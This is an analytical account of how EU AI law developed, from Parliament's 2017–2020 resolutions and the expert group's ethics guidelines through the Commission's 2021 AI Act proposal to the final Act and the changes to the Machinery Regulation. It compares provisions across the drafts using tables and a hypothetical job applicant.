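The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. The EU first printed the date as 14 January and then corrected it, as a table by IBF Solutions shows. *How the EU Machinery Regulation will affect your business*, by the Swedish research institute RISE, still gave 20 January in autumn 2026.

In a joint paper, four European manufacturers' associations, including those for construction equipment and machine tools, asked for the rules on self-learning safety components to be delayed by at least 24 months. They argued that nobody had settled what "self-evolving" meant. Many safety systems learn from data before sale and never change afterwards, and it is unclear whether these count as "self-evolving". The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed any delay in November 2025, arguing that AI with a safety function is high-risk for good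 reason. When the associations updated their paper in March 2026, they dropped the AI request without explanation and kept only their objections to the cybersecurity rules.

The EU changed the AI Act instead. An annex to the Act contains two lists of product laws. For products covered by the first list, companies must meet the Act's high-risk duties directly if an AI component is critical to safety. For products covered by the second, such as cars and aircraft, very little of the Act applies directly, and AI requirements reach companies through the product's own law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of a simplification package known as the Digital Omnibus, moved machinery from the first list to the second, with effect from 27 July 2026. Parliament and the Council gave possible overlap between the AI Act and the machinery law as a reason.

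The Commission must now add AI requirements equivalent to the AI Act's to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which it adopts itself and which Parliament or the Council can block. These must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems and its duties on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028. According to the French occupational-safety body EUROGIP, a manufacturer will in principle no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

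In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, ETUC officials Ståhl and Romani (2026) describe the result as a two-year limbo. They imagine a forklift whose AI should brake before a collision but fails to recognise a colleague who steps out from behind a stack of boxes. No record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. They argue that makers can rely on standards written for the AI Act until the new requirements exist, but that standards cannot create protections the law does not guarantee.

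The legal gap is real but less serious than it sounds, because in the same law Parliament and the Council postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties for AI in all products from August 2027 to August 2028. Machinery would therefore have had no such duties before then anyway. The Machinery Regulation's own rules on self-evolving systems start in January 2027, but whether they cover the forklift depends on what "self-evolving" means, which is unsettled. The larger risk is that the Commission will be late in writing equivalent requirements for machinery. If they aren't ready by 2 August 2028, makers of machines won't have to meet them, while makers of lifts or toys will have to meet the AI Act's.

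Ståhl and Romani also fear that legislators will narrow the term "safety component" further, which could take AI-assisted braking out of the high-risk category. Under the definition adopted in July 2026, a component counts if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. An emergency brake clearly meets this definition.

### From robots to software

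While the machinery review continued, the Commission shifted its main attention from robots to software, prompted at least as much by national leaders as by Parliament. In October 2017 the European Council, the body of heads of state and government, invited the Commission to present a European approach to AI by early 2018. The Commission did so in April 2018 with a policy paper, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*.

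In its April 2018 communication, "Artificial Intelligence for Europe", the Commission defined AI as systems that analyse their surroundings and act, with some autonomy, to achieve specific goals. Such systems could be pure software, such as search engines and face recognition, or part of devices such as robots, cars and drones. Parliament's 2017 definition had required a physical body. The Commission planned to raise its own spending on AI research to €1.5 billion for 2018 to 2020 and wanted public and private investment across the EU to reach €20 billion by the end of 2020. It promised ethics guidelines but announced no general law on AI.

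In June 2018 the Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group of 52 people from companies, universities and civil society to write the guidelines. Mahler counts the Commission's expert groups as part of its answer to the 2017 resolution, and this one resembles the advisory body the Commission had offered in its May 2017 reply. But it was temporary and had no power over anyone, while Parliament had envisaged a permanent agency. The EU had no AI body with enforcement powers until 2024, when the Commission set up the AI Office within its own departments.

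The group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. In them it set out seven requirements that an AI system should meet throughout its life:

1. Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions about the system and intervene in what it does.
2. Technical robustness and safety: it withstands attacks, has a fallback plan and gives accurate, reproducible results.
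3. Privacy and data governance: its developers protect personal data and check the quality of the data they use.
4. Transparency: others can trace and explain its decisions, and people know when they are dealing with an AI system.
5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: developers avoid unfair bias and make the system accessible.
6. Societal and environmental well-being: they consider its effects on society, democracy and the environment.
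7. Accountability: outsiders can audit it, and people who suffer harm have a way to obtain redress.

The guidelines were voluntary, as Parliament's 2017 code for robotics engineers would have been. The expert group's December 2018 draft of the guidelines listed the same four principles as Parliament's code and added "explicability", the idea that people should be able to understand how a system works and who answers for it. Parliament and the experts most likely drew on a common source, though by the wording test the experts appear to have borrowed directly from the code. The four shared principles came from medical ethics, and a project led by Luciano Floridi, a philosopher who was also a member of the group, had published the same list of five a month before the draft.

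Some members thought the group had given away too much. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher who worked on its list of uses that Europe should never allow, called the outcome "ethics washing" in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*. He counted only four ethicists among the 52 members and recalled that the chair had asked him to remove the word "non-negotiable". In the final text, the scoring of citizens and lethal autonomous weapons appeared among examples of "critical concerns" instead of as prohibitions. (On weapons, Parliament had been firmer in September 2018, when it adopted a resolution urging an international ban on those that select and attack targets without meaningful human control.)

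### Parliament advises caution in 2019

On 12 February 2019, two months before the guidelines appeared, Parliament adopted a resolution on an industrial policy for AI and robotics by 572 votes to 54, with 45 abstentions. The own-initiative resolution came from the industry committee, which had approved it on 14 January. SwissCore's *AI and Robotics Policy Moving forward* interpreted the committee's vote as an impetus for the Parliament to be elected that May.

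Most of the resolution concerned skills, investment and which sectors should get public money. On regulation, members told the Commission that a comprehensive law on AI "should be approached with caution", according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Comprehensive European industrial policy on artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019). They reasoned that "AI" covers everything from simple automation to general artificial intelligence, so rules for particular sectors could be both general enough and precise enough to be meaningful to industry.

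In the same resolution they revived the agency, and in a stronger form than in 2017. They asked the Commission and member states to consider a European regulator that would:

- sort algorithms and their areas of use by the harm they could do to citizens;
- investigate suspected breaches of human rights, for example on evidence from a whistle-blower;
- examine impact assessments of the most consequential systems and approve or reject their use in highly sensitive or safety-critical areas, such as private health care.

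The last power would amount to licensing, which is hard to reconcile with a warning against a comprehensive law. Members may have seen no contradiction, since a regulator could in theory work under separate rules for each sector, but they did not explain where the regulator's legal powers would come from.

They also asked for penalties for manipulating people's perceptions through personalised content, for example before an election, and raised the problem of authorities or companies ranking citizens. Both subjects returned when the EU debated which uses of AI to ban. The expert group was working on citizen scoring at the same time, so the resolution is at best one of two sources for that idea.

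The February 2019 resolution makes it harder to argue that Parliament led the Commission towards a single AI law. In that resolution, its last formal advice before the Commission changed course, Parliament urged caution about such a law, and it did not ask for one until October 2020.

### A hundred days and a two-part test

The change of course came in July 2019. In the *Political Guidelines* that also contained her pledge on Article 225 requests, von der Leyen promised that in her first 100 days she would "put forward legislation for a coordinated European approach" to the human and ethical implications of AI. The expert group had favoured rules proportionate to risk in its policy recommendations, published three weeks earlier.

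Von der Leyen took office on 1 December 2019. On 19 February 2020, her 81st day, the Commission published *On Artificial Intelligence*, a white paper setting out options for a law and inviting public comment. She missed her deadline for legislation, as the Commission did not propose a bill until April 2021. But with the white paper, the Commission had publicly committed itself to much of what a law would contain before Parliament had voted on a draft of its own.

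The Commission noted that existing EU law already reflected several of the expert group's seven requirements, but that in many sectors no law specifically covered transparency, traceability and human oversight. It therefore proposed binding duties for high-risk uses only. These would cover training data, record-keeping, information for users, accuracy and robustness, and human oversight, with an assessment before sale. Providers of other systems could volunteer for a quality label.

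An AI application would be high-risk if it was used in a sector where significant risks were to be expected and the particular use was also likely to create such risks. The law would list the sectors exhaustively, and the Commission's examples were health care, transport, energy and parts of the public sector. The risks from a particular use included injury, death, serious material damage and effects on a person's rights. This second condition would exempt harmless software in a high-risk sector, and the Commission's example was a hospital's appointment system.

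| Application | Risky sector? | Risky use? | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital appointment system | Yes | No | No |
| Software that looks for tumours in scans | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A bank's software for refusing loans | Not among the examples | Yes | No, unless the law lists banking |
| Software that selects job applicants | Not among the examples | Yes | Yes, by exception |
| Face recognition at a distance | Any | Yes | Yes, by exception |

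The last two rows show the test's weak point. Employers in every sector recruit people, and anyone with cameras can identify passers-by, so no list of sectors would capture either use. The Commission therefore treated both as high-risk wherever they occurred. The loan software got no such exception. A refused loan can change someone's life as much as a rejected job application, but the software would escape the binding duties unless legislators added banks to the list.

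A draft of the white paper that leaked in January 2020 suggested a temporary ban of three to five years on face recognition in public places. The Commission left the ban out of the published version and called for a broad European debate on when, if ever, such use could be justified.

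## Parliament's 2020 draft regulation on AI ethics and the Commission's AI Act proposal of 2021

Parliament's legal affairs committee was already drafting its own law before the public consultation on the white paper closed in June 2020. Its rapporteur, the Spanish Socialist Ibán García del Blanco, went further than Delvaux had in 2017 by attaching a complete draft regulation of 24 articles, with an annex of high-risk uses.

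Seven other committees sent opinions, and members settled their differences in 75 pages of compromises, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament Committee on Legal Affairs says high risk technologies*. Two of the changes weakened the text. García del Blanco's first draft, from spring 2020, required that people be able to take back control of any AI system at any time. The committee limited this to high-risk systems and to moments "when needed". He had also proposed a European Agency for Artificial Intelligence, which was to help develop a certificate for AI systems. One of the amendments on Parltrack replaces the agency with the Commission, and the committee eventually left it to the Commission to decide which EU bodies should coordinate the work. The rapporteur's explanatory statement at the end of the report still refers to establishing a European agency, apparently because nobody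 updated it. Parliament had now raised the idea of an agency in 2017, 2019 and 2020 without insisting on one.

The committee's version is the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020). The full Parliament adopted it on 20 October with the same article numbers and annex, as the Polish edition of the Official Journal shows (European Parliament, *Ramy aspektów etycznych sztucznej inteligencji, robotyki i powiązanych z nimi technologii*, 2020). The main difference is in the cross-references, many of which pointed to the wrong article in the committee's version. The adopted text still has some of these errors. For example, Article 14 refers to Article 20 for the Commission's power to update the high-risk list, but that power is in Article 21. The Commission would have had to redraft the text before proposing it.

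### What developers and users would have had to do

Under Article 5, anyone who develops, deploys or uses any AI in the EU must respect human dignity, autonomy, safety and data protection law. These duties mostly restate existing ones. The substantial rules, in Articles 6 to 13, apply only to high-risk systems. They bind the developer, who controls how the technology is developed; the deployer, who manages and benefits from its operation or puts it on the market; and anyone else who uses it.

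Article 7 requires "full human oversight at any time". People must be able to regain full control when they need to, including by altering or halting the system. In a recital, Parliament added that technical complexity must never prevent a deployer or user from triggering a fail-safe shutdown or returning the system to an earlier, safe state. The idea of returning to an earlier state comes from "reversibility" in the 2017 code for robotics engineers.

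Article 8 requires high-risk systems to be secure against attack, have a fall-back plan, perform reliably and accurately, warn of likely errors, tell users that they are dealing with AI, and allow someone to switch off a faulty function. Developers must document the system's elements and phases well enough for a public authority to check them, and be able to prove that they comply.

Two items on the list would have caused trouble. One required all operations to be reproducible, which is hard for a system that keeps learning after sale. The other required systems to be developed in an "easily explainable manner", although members conceded in paragraph 23 of the same resolution that it is not always possible to explain why a model reached a particular result. That concession was more realistic than Parliament's demand in 2017, but it did not appear in the article that would have bound companies.

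Under Article 9, the software and data of a high-risk system "shall be unbiased" and must not discriminate on grounds including race, gender, disability, economic status, education and criminal record. Different treatment is allowed only if it serves a legitimate aim, is proportionate and has no gentler alternative. The word "unbiased" is hard to apply because Article 4 defines bias as a prejudiced "perception" of a person, which a spreadsheet of past hires cannot have. Under a recital's more usable test, a system is biased if it produces poor results for a group because of prejudice about the group's traits. Still, no developer can show that a system is completely free of bias, so an authority would have had to decide how much bias to allow.

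Articles 10 and 11 are the least like ordinary product rules. A high-risk system must not interfere in elections or contribute to disinformation, must respect workers' rights and intellectual property, must promote quality education and digital literacy, and must not widen the gender gap. A public authority must also assess each system's environmental sustainability, including its energy use, waste and carbon footprint, and ensure measures are in place to limit the damage. Most of Article 10 works as a prohibition, but it is hard to see how the maker of a system that controls a power grid would comply with the duty to promote education.

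Article 12 of Parliament's draft would let only public authorities use remote identification, such as face recognition, in public areas, and only for purposes of substantial public interest. They would have to disclose the use to the public and limit it to specific aims, places and periods. A recital mentions protecting people and handling national emergencies as such purposes, and rules out protecting property.

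Article 13 gives any person or company a right to seek redress for harm that a high-risk system causes in breach of the rules. Parliament defined harm broadly to include financial loss, loss of privacy and the loss of a job or educational opportunity.

### Assessment by a public authority

Article 18 would have required each member state to designate an independent supervisory authority. The authority would have decided whether a technology was high-risk (Article 14), assessed whether high-risk systems complied with Articles 6 to 12, and continued to monitor them (Article 15). Systems that passed the assessment would have received a "European certificate of ethical compliance" under Article 16. Companies whose systems were not high-risk could have applied for the certificate voluntarily. In paragraph 136, members also suggested that governments could make the certificate a condition for buying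 high-risk AI.

The authority would also set governance standards under Article 17, advise small companies, host a forum for researchers and civil society, and act as the first point of contact for anyone who suspected a breach. This was a lot of work, and in 2020 hardly any national body employed people who could audit a machine-learning system. Parliament asked only that member states provide "sufficient funding".

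The draft contains no article on fines and none that forbids the sale of a high-risk system without a certificate. Member states would have had to take "all measures necessary" to implement the regulation, so national parliaments could have added penalties, but these might have differed across the 27 countries. One reason the European Parliament gave for an EU regulation was to avoid this kind of fragmentation.

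The annex names eight sectors and 14 uses. The sectors are employment, education, health care, transport, energy, parts of the public sector, defence and security, and finance. The uses include recruitment, grading students, granting loans, medical treatment, automated driving, political campaigns, autonomous military systems and waste management. The list is "cumulative", so a system must match both a sector and a use. By adding finance, Parliament covered loan software, which the white paper's examples had left out.

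Parliament's cumulative test required both a listed sector and a listed use, which as written excluded some of the uses on its own list. A political party that uses AI to target voters is engaged in a listed use but belongs to none of the eight sectors, because the public sector entry covers only asylum, migration, border control, the courts and social security. Waste management and emissions control also lack a matching sector unless they count as energy. The Commission could have added sectors later.

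A supporting study from Parliament's research service, *European framework on ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (Evas, 2020), estimated that common EU rules on AI ethics could add €294.9 billion to the EU's GDP and 4.6 million jobs by 2030. Such precise figures deserve little weight, because lawmakers had not yet settled what the law would say.

### The Commission's proposal

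The Commission published its proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act on 21 April 2021, half a year before the deadline. Unlike Parliament's 2020 draft, the proposal did not mention ethics in its title. The European Commission's *Harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) takes the form of a product safety law that also protects fundamental rights.

The proposal bans harmful subliminal manipulation, exploiting the vulnerabilities of children or people with disabilities, social scoring by public authorities, and most live face recognition by police in public places. High-risk systems may go on sale if they meet requirements on risk management, training data, documentation, logs, information for users, human oversight, accuracy and security. People must be told when they encounter chatbots, deepfakes or systems that read emotions. Companies can write voluntary codes for all other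 systems. The heaviest fines are €30 million or 6 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

| Subject | Parliament's draft, October 2020 | Commission's proposal, April 2021 | Outcome | Earlier source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test for high risk | Both sector and use on a list | Specific uses in eight areas, plus safety-critical AI in some regulated products | Changed | White paper, EU product law |
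| Human oversight | Full oversight at any time, with power to halt | People can oversee the system while in use and stop it | Carried over | Expert group, white paper |
| Safety and accuracy | Secure, accurate, with a fall-back plan | Secure, accurate and robust | Carried over | Expert group, white paper |
| Traceability | Documents that an authority can check | Technical documents and automatic logs | Carried over | White paper, EU product law |
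| Bias | Systems "shall be unbiased" | Quality rules for training data, with checks for bias | Changed | Expert group, white paper |
| Elections, disinformation, gender gap | Binding duties | Voluntary codes, which may cover diversity in development teams | Dropped | Expert group, in part |
| Environment | Public authority assesses each system | Voluntary codes | Changed | Expert group |
| Face recognition in public places | Public authorities only | Ban on live use by police, with three exceptions | Changed | White paper's call for a debate |
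| Redress | Right to seek redress | Nothing | Dropped | Expert group |
| Who checks | Public authority | Usually the provider | Changed | EU product law |
| Proof of compliance | Certificate of ethical compliance | CE mark | Changed | EU product law |
| Supervision | National authorities, EU coordination | National authorities and a European AI Board | Carried over | EU data protection law |
| Whistle-blowers | EU protection applies | Nothing | Dropped | 2019 directive on whistle-blowers |
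| Effects on rights | Public bodies should assess them before use (in a recital) | Nothing | Dropped | EU data protection law |
| Military AI | Included | Excluded | Dropped | None in the white paper |

The largest change is in who checks compliance. For most of the uses on its list, including recruitment, credit scoring and exam marking, the Commission let providers assess their own systems. Remote biometric identification needed an outside assessor unless the provider had fully applied official technical standards. AI in a medical device or a lift went through the checks that already applied to that product.

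The Commission argued in its explanatory memorandum that self-assessment followed by strong enforcement was reasonable because "expertise for auditing is only now being accumulated". It estimated that compliance for an average high-risk system, priced at about €170,000, would cost €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The argument about expertise applies fully to Parliament's plan, under which authorities without auditors would have had to examine every high-risk system in the EU. However, the same authorities would have to carry out the strong enforcement that the Commission proposed, which weakens its argument.

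The two texts are hard to rank by strictness, as their rules on face recognition show. Under the Commission's proposal, police could use live face recognition in public places only to search for specific victims of crime or missing children, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects of serious crimes. A court or independent authority had to approve each use, in advance except in emergencies. Parliament's condition of "substantial public interest" was much looser, but its text would have barred private companies from using the technology, and the Commission's did not. The Commission's proposal would have let a supermarket use face recognition to spot known shoplifters at the door if the system met the high-risk requirements, although data protection law would probably have prevented this.

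The Commission held that documentation, logs and checks after sale would enable people to obtain redress under other laws. Such evidence does help a claimant, but the proposal placed duties on providers and users without giving the people on whom AI systems are used a right of complaint, which Parliament had wanted.

The texts are closer on supervision. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission*, Article 59 of the proposal requires each country to designate authorities, and Article 56 creates a board to advise and assist the Commission. The Commission would chair the board, which would consist of national authorities and the EU's data protection supervisor. This committee falls well short of the agency in García del Blanco's first draft.

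### Requests from 2017 that came back

Five of Parliament's requests about robots reappear in the 2021 proposal, in a form that covers software.

| Request in 2017 | Draft of 2020 | Proposal of 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| A "black box" that records every transaction | Documentation; a black box only for military AI, in the resolution itself | Automatic logs for high-risk systems |
| Kill switches | Power to halt the system or return it to a safe state | A "stop" button or similar procedure |
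| People can tell that they are dealing with a robot | Duty to inform users, for high-risk systems | Duty to inform people, for any system that interacts with them, unless it is obvious |
| EU register of advanced robots | Commission's list of high-risk technologies | Public EU database of high-risk systems |
| Places to test robots in real conditions | Nothing | "Regulatory sandboxes", in which companies try out systems under an authority's supervision |

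On dates alone this is Parliament's best evidence, since the 2017 resolution came before the expert group's guidelines and the white paper, but all five ideas were common in other fields. EU machinery law had required emergency stops for decades. Flight recorders are the obvious model for the black box. The expert group's guidelines already covered disclosure. The EU was already building a database of medical devices under a 2017 regulation. Financial regulators had used sandboxes since the British one opened in 2016. In November 2020 the Council called on the Commission to consider sandboxes for legislation generally.

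Of Parliament's requests, the register most plausibly carried over into the Commission's proposal, because Parliament asked for a public record of intelligent machines twice and a database of software is not a standard feature of product safety law. But its purpose had changed from tracing a robot's compensation fund to showing authorities and the public which types of system are on the market. The database also leaves out AI inside regulated products such as machines, and so most physical robots, the register's original subject. The case for the sandbox is even weaker, because Parliament did not repeat that request in its 2020 draft.

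Only the duty to inform people is broader in the Commission's proposal than in Parliament's 2020 draft regulation. Parliament's draft applies it to high-risk systems, while the Commission's proposal also requires an ordinary customer service chatbot to be recognisable as a machine.

### One job applicant under both texts

Suppose a software company in Valencia sells a tool that reads CVs and ranks applicants. A supermarket chain in Lyon uses it for a post that attracts 400 applicants, interviews the top 20 and automatically rejects the rest. One has ten years of experience and a two-year gap for childcare, and the tool ranks her 212th. The developers trained it on records of past hires, few of whom had career gaps.

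Parliament's draft lists employment as a high-risk sector and recruitment as a high-risk use. A national authority confirms that the tool is high-risk and then examines it, though Parliament did not settle whether the Spanish or the French authority would do this. The examiners look at the tool's accuracy, security, documentation and environmental footprint, and at whether it disadvantages women. The bias test is awkward in recruitment because education is a forbidden ground for discrimination, yet employers routinely select by education. The company would have to rely on the exception for legitimate aims, which under a recital can include objective job requirements. Penalising a childcare gap would be much harder to justify, and a competent examiner who tested the tool on pairs of matching CVs, with and without a gap, would probably find the problem. If the company passes, it gets its certificate.

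Paragraph 13 of the resolution called for an "ex-ante" assessment, meaning one done in advance, but Article 15 of the draft regulation set no date for it. A strict authority could have made the assessment a condition for sale, while an overstretched one could have let a tool run for a year before assessing it.

In paragraph 110 of the resolution, members wrote that job applicants should be told in writing when an employer is using AI and how to ask for a human review. The annexed regulation has no matching article, so the Commission would have left this out even if it had adopted the draft word for word. Article 8 would not have helped the rejected applicant, because it protects "users" who interact with a system, and she only sent in a CV. However, she could have complained to the national authority, which would then have had to carry out a compliance assessment. She could also have sought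 redress, because the loss of a job opportunity counts as harm, if she could show that it resulted from a breach of the rules.

Under the Commission's proposal, recruitment software is high-risk because it is listed in an annex, so no authority has to decide whether it qualifies. The company in Valencia does the assessment itself, before the first sale. It must identify the risks, examine its training data for possible bias, write the technical documentation and build in logs and human oversight. It then signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark and enters the tool in the EU database, all without a public body examining the tool. The supermarket chain must follow the instructions, monitor how the tool performs and keep the logs it controls.

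A market surveillance authority can inspect the tool later and demand the documentation, the training data and, if necessary, the source code. The company must report any serious incident, or any malfunction that breaches fundamental rights law, within 15 days of learning of it. But someone has to notice the problem first, and a rejected applicant sees only her own result. A pattern of discrimination becomes visible only across hundreds of applications.

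The Commission's 2021 proposal gives no direct rights to a person ranked by a supermarket's AI tool. The duty to inform people covers systems that interact with them, such as chatbots, but not a ranking tool that works out of sight. She has no right under the proposal to complain or to receive an explanation. She might learn from the public database that the tool exists, but not that the supermarket used it.

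She has remedies under other laws. The EU's data protection regulation lets people contest decisions made solely by automated means and ask for a human to intervene. Her automatic rejection probably qualifies, though it would not if a recruiter had first reviewed the list and made a real decision. She could also sue for sex discrimination if she learned enough to suspect it.

Parliament's text is clearly better for the applicant on paper, and it would have had an independent examiner assess the tool. Whether she would have been better off in practice depends on whether the authorities would have had examiners to do the work. Without them, Parliament's requirement would not have protected her, while the Commission's version at least attaches a heavy fine to a false declaration.

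### How the Commission acknowledged the resolution

In the explanatory memorandum, the Commission traces the proposal to von der Leyen's 2019 promise of AI legislation and to the white paper, and says it also responds to explicit requests from Parliament and the European Council. The Commission describes the October 2020 resolutions, notes that the one on ethics includes the text of a regulation, and states that the proposal "takes into account the aforementioned resolution of the European Parliament" while fully respecting proportionality, subsidiarity and better law-making.

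Those three conditions come directly from von der Leyen's pledge on Article 225 requests, which the Commission cites in the same sentence. The acknowledgement therefore records that the Commission had kept a political promise, but it does not identify any article that officials took from Parliament's draft. The Commission could have written "takes into account" even if it had rejected most of that draft.

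The Commission went a little further in the proposal's recitals, writing that the regulation ensures the protection of ethical principles, "as specifically requested by the European Parliament". The phrase remained through three years of negotiation and is in the AI Act today, with a footnote to the resolution. It is more a courtesy than a description, because the Commission had replaced the ethical principles with product requirements.

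Other accounts differ in which institution they emphasize. *Artificial intelligence act*, a briefing from Parliament's research service, describes Parliament as leading the EU-level debate since 2017. *Commission Proposes Artificial Intelligence Act*, in the EU criminal law journal eucrim, presents the proposal as carrying out the second objective of the Commission's white paper, to address the risks of certain uses of AI.

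### Influence or coincidence

Judging by the dates, the bill more likely came from the white paper, which was published eight months before Parliament's vote. The Commission's work programme for 2021, published on 19 October 2020, listed a legislative follow-up to the white paper, and Parliament adopted its request the next day. The Commission had therefore already announced the bill that Parliament was asking for. Members knew this, since in paragraph 9 they called their request "a follow up to the White Paper".

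On 12 February 2020, a week before the white paper, Parliament adopted a resolution on automated decision-making that called for a risk-based approach, as reported in Agence Europe's *Parliament validates its position on artificial intelligence* (2020). The resolution came too late to shape the white paper, a draft of which had leaked in January. The expert group had already recommended proportionate rules in 2019, as had a German government commission on data ethics in October of that year. The German commission proposed five levels, from no regulation to a complete ban, and the European Commission cited them in the white paper. The 2021 proposal, with banned practices at the top and voluntary codes at the bottom, looks much more like the German scheme than like Parliament's draft, which has no list of banned practices.

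The wording also suggests borrowing, mostly by Parliament from the Commission. The terms "exhaustive" list and "cumulative" criteria come from the white paper. Parliament's annex lists almost the same public-sector areas (asylum, migration, border controls, judiciary, social security) as a footnote in the white paper. Parliament took its definition of AI from the Commission's 2018 policy paper and acknowledged this in a footnote. In 2021 the Commission abandoned both the definition and the two-part test, replacing the test with a list of specific uses. This avoids the problem of the political party that falls under no sector.

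Parliament's draft differed from the white paper in requiring a public authority to assess every high-risk system, creating an ethical certificate, imposing binding environmental and gender equality duties, and granting a right to redress. The Commission dropped or weakened each of these provisions. The ones it kept, such as human oversight, accuracy and documentation, were ones it had already proposed itself.

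The best case that Parliament influenced the proposal's content is limited to education and credit. The white paper's examples of high-risk AI included neither. Parliament listed both, with student grading and the granting of loans as specific uses, and six months later the Commission's list included systems that assess students and systems that evaluate creditworthiness. The inclusion of credit could also have come from the data protection regulation, whose preamble had used the automatic refusal of an online loan as a standard example since 2016. Parliament's influence is harder to rule out for education. The British government had abandoned an algorithm for school-leaving grades in August 2020 after student protests, and officials in Brussels could easily have concluded on their own that such systems were high-risk. But they also had Parliament's annex, and it is reasonable to attribute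 some influence to it.

Parliament probably affected the politics around the Commission's proposal more than the text itself. It had dropped its caution of February 2019 and voted by a wide margin for a comprehensive AI law, with support from the centre-right and the liberals as well as the left. The Commission, which was about to propose the first general law on AI, now knew that Parliament wanted one and which gaps members were likely to raise again once they could amend the bill.

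## What Parliament put back when it amended the AI Act

After the Commission published its bill in April 2021, Parliament could amend a proposed AI law instead of asking for one. When members found something missing from the bill, they could draw on the 2020 ethics resolution, whose text the political groups had already compromised on.

Parliament adopted its amendments on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to *Artificial intelligence act*, the summary in its legislative database. Negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission reached a deal on 8 December 2023 after three days of talks. Parliament approved the agreed text in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024.

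### The members who worked on both

The bill had two rapporteurs, the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei and the Romanian liberal Dragoş Tudorache, who had chaired Parliament's special committee on AI. Axel Voss, the German Christian Democrat who had drafted the 2020 liability request, also drafted that committee's resolution. He then worked on the AI Act as the EPP's shadow rapporteur, the member who negotiates a file for a political group. Petar Vitanov, a Bulgarian Socialist, did the same for his group after drafting a 2021 resolution on AI in criminal law. These negotiators knew the earlier texts, but that alone doesn't show which article came from which text.

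Parliament passed the special committee's resolution on AI in a digital age in May 2022, by 495 votes to 34 with 102 abstentions. It added little to the Commission's bill. The European Parliament's summary, *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age*, describes a roadmap to 2030 that is mostly about investment, data, cloud computing and skills. Members wanted digital laws to take the form of regulations, with stricter rules for riskier uses, and the bill already did both. They also asked for an AI skills framework for individuals and opposed public funding for mass surveillance and social scoring systems.

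Members disagreed over whether to create an EU agency for AI, an idea Parliament had raised in 2017, 2019 and 2020. Voss's draft preferred a board to "a costly new EU Agency for AI". In the European Parliament's *Amendments 826* (2021), the file of proposed changes, Ibán García del Blanco and other Socialists asked again for the agency that the legal affairs committee had removed from his 2020 draft. Another group of Socialists again proposed the powerful regulator from the 2019 resolution, including its example of private health care. Tudorache and Stéphane Séjourné proposed keeping the board but deleting the remark about cost. Séjourné and five other liberals "strongly" preferred the board in another amendment, which opened with a call for consistent EU-wide coordination, implementation and enforcement. The summary of the adopted resolution includes that call but mentions neither a board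 nor an agency.

A year later Parliament asked for an independent "AI Office" with its own legal personality, which would in effect have been an agency. The negotiators made it a department of the Commission instead and added a board of national representatives.

### Seven ideas the Commission had dropped or weakened

The 2021 proposal contained none of the following ideas, apart from voluntary codes on the environment.

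| Idea | Parliament's draft, 2020 | Parliament's amendments, 2023 | AI Act, 2024 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing effects on fundamental rights | Public authorities, in a recital | Almost every deployer of a listed high-risk system | Public services, credit scoring, life and health insurance | Restored |
| Complaints | Authority must check compliance after a suspected breach | Right to complain, and to challenge the authority in court | Right to complain | Restored, weaker |
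| Explanations | High-risk systems must be "easily explainable" | Right to an explanation of a decision | Right to an explanation of a decision | Restored, altered |
| Whistle-blowers | EU protection applies | EU protection applies | EU protection applies | Restored |
| Elections | Political campaigns are a high-risk use | Systems meant to sway voters are high-risk | Systems meant to sway voters are high-risk | Restored |
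| AI literacy | An aim for education | A duty on governments and companies | A duty on companies, for their staff | Restored, narrower |
| Environment | Authority assesses each high-risk system | Records of energy use | Voluntary codes, technical standards | Changed |

The 2020 draft asked only public authorities to assess an AI system's effects on people's rights, and it did so only in recital 40, with no article requiring it. Parliament's 2023 version also required private companies to do the assessment, give representatives of the people affected six weeks to respond, and write a plan to reduce the harm. A deployer that couldn't produce a plan was not allowed to use the system.

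The negotiators narrowed this duty. Under the final text, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, it falls on public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of systems for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must describe how and for how long they will use the system, whom it will affect, the likely harms, the human oversight, and what they will do if things go wrong, then notify the market surveillance authority. The final text still requires a plan but drops the duty to refrain from using the system without one.

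The 2020 resolution came early enough to be the source of the 2023 amendment, but there are other serious candidates. EU data protection law already required impact assessments for risky uses of personal data. In July 2021 the Dutch interior ministry published a method for assessing the effect of algorithms on human rights. That November, more than 100 civil society organisations asked for the AI Act to include a mandatory assessment, along with rights to complain and to an explanation. The 2023 amendment covers private deployers, as those organisations wanted, whereas recital 40 did not cover them. I expect that the campaign explains most of the amendment, and that the resolution served as proof that a large majority had once accepted the principle.

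Under Article 85 of the Act, anyone with grounds to think that someone has broken the rules may complain to a market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work but doesn't have to give the complainant a decision. The 2020 draft would have required the authority to carry out a compliance assessment.

Article 86 gives a person a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer when a decision is based on the output of a listed high-risk system and seriously affects them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This is much easier to provide than the account of a system's computations that Parliament demanded in 2017, because a deployer can comply without knowing how the model works inside, as long as it knows how it used the output.

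Under the Act, the woman whose CV the supermarket chain's software ranked 212th out of 400 must be told that the chain uses a high-risk system in the decision, and she can ask for an explanation and complain. The Commission's proposal would have given her none of these rights. But the chain does not have to assess the effect on applicants' rights, because it is a private company and recruitment is outside Article 27. Parliament's 2023 text would also have required that assessment.

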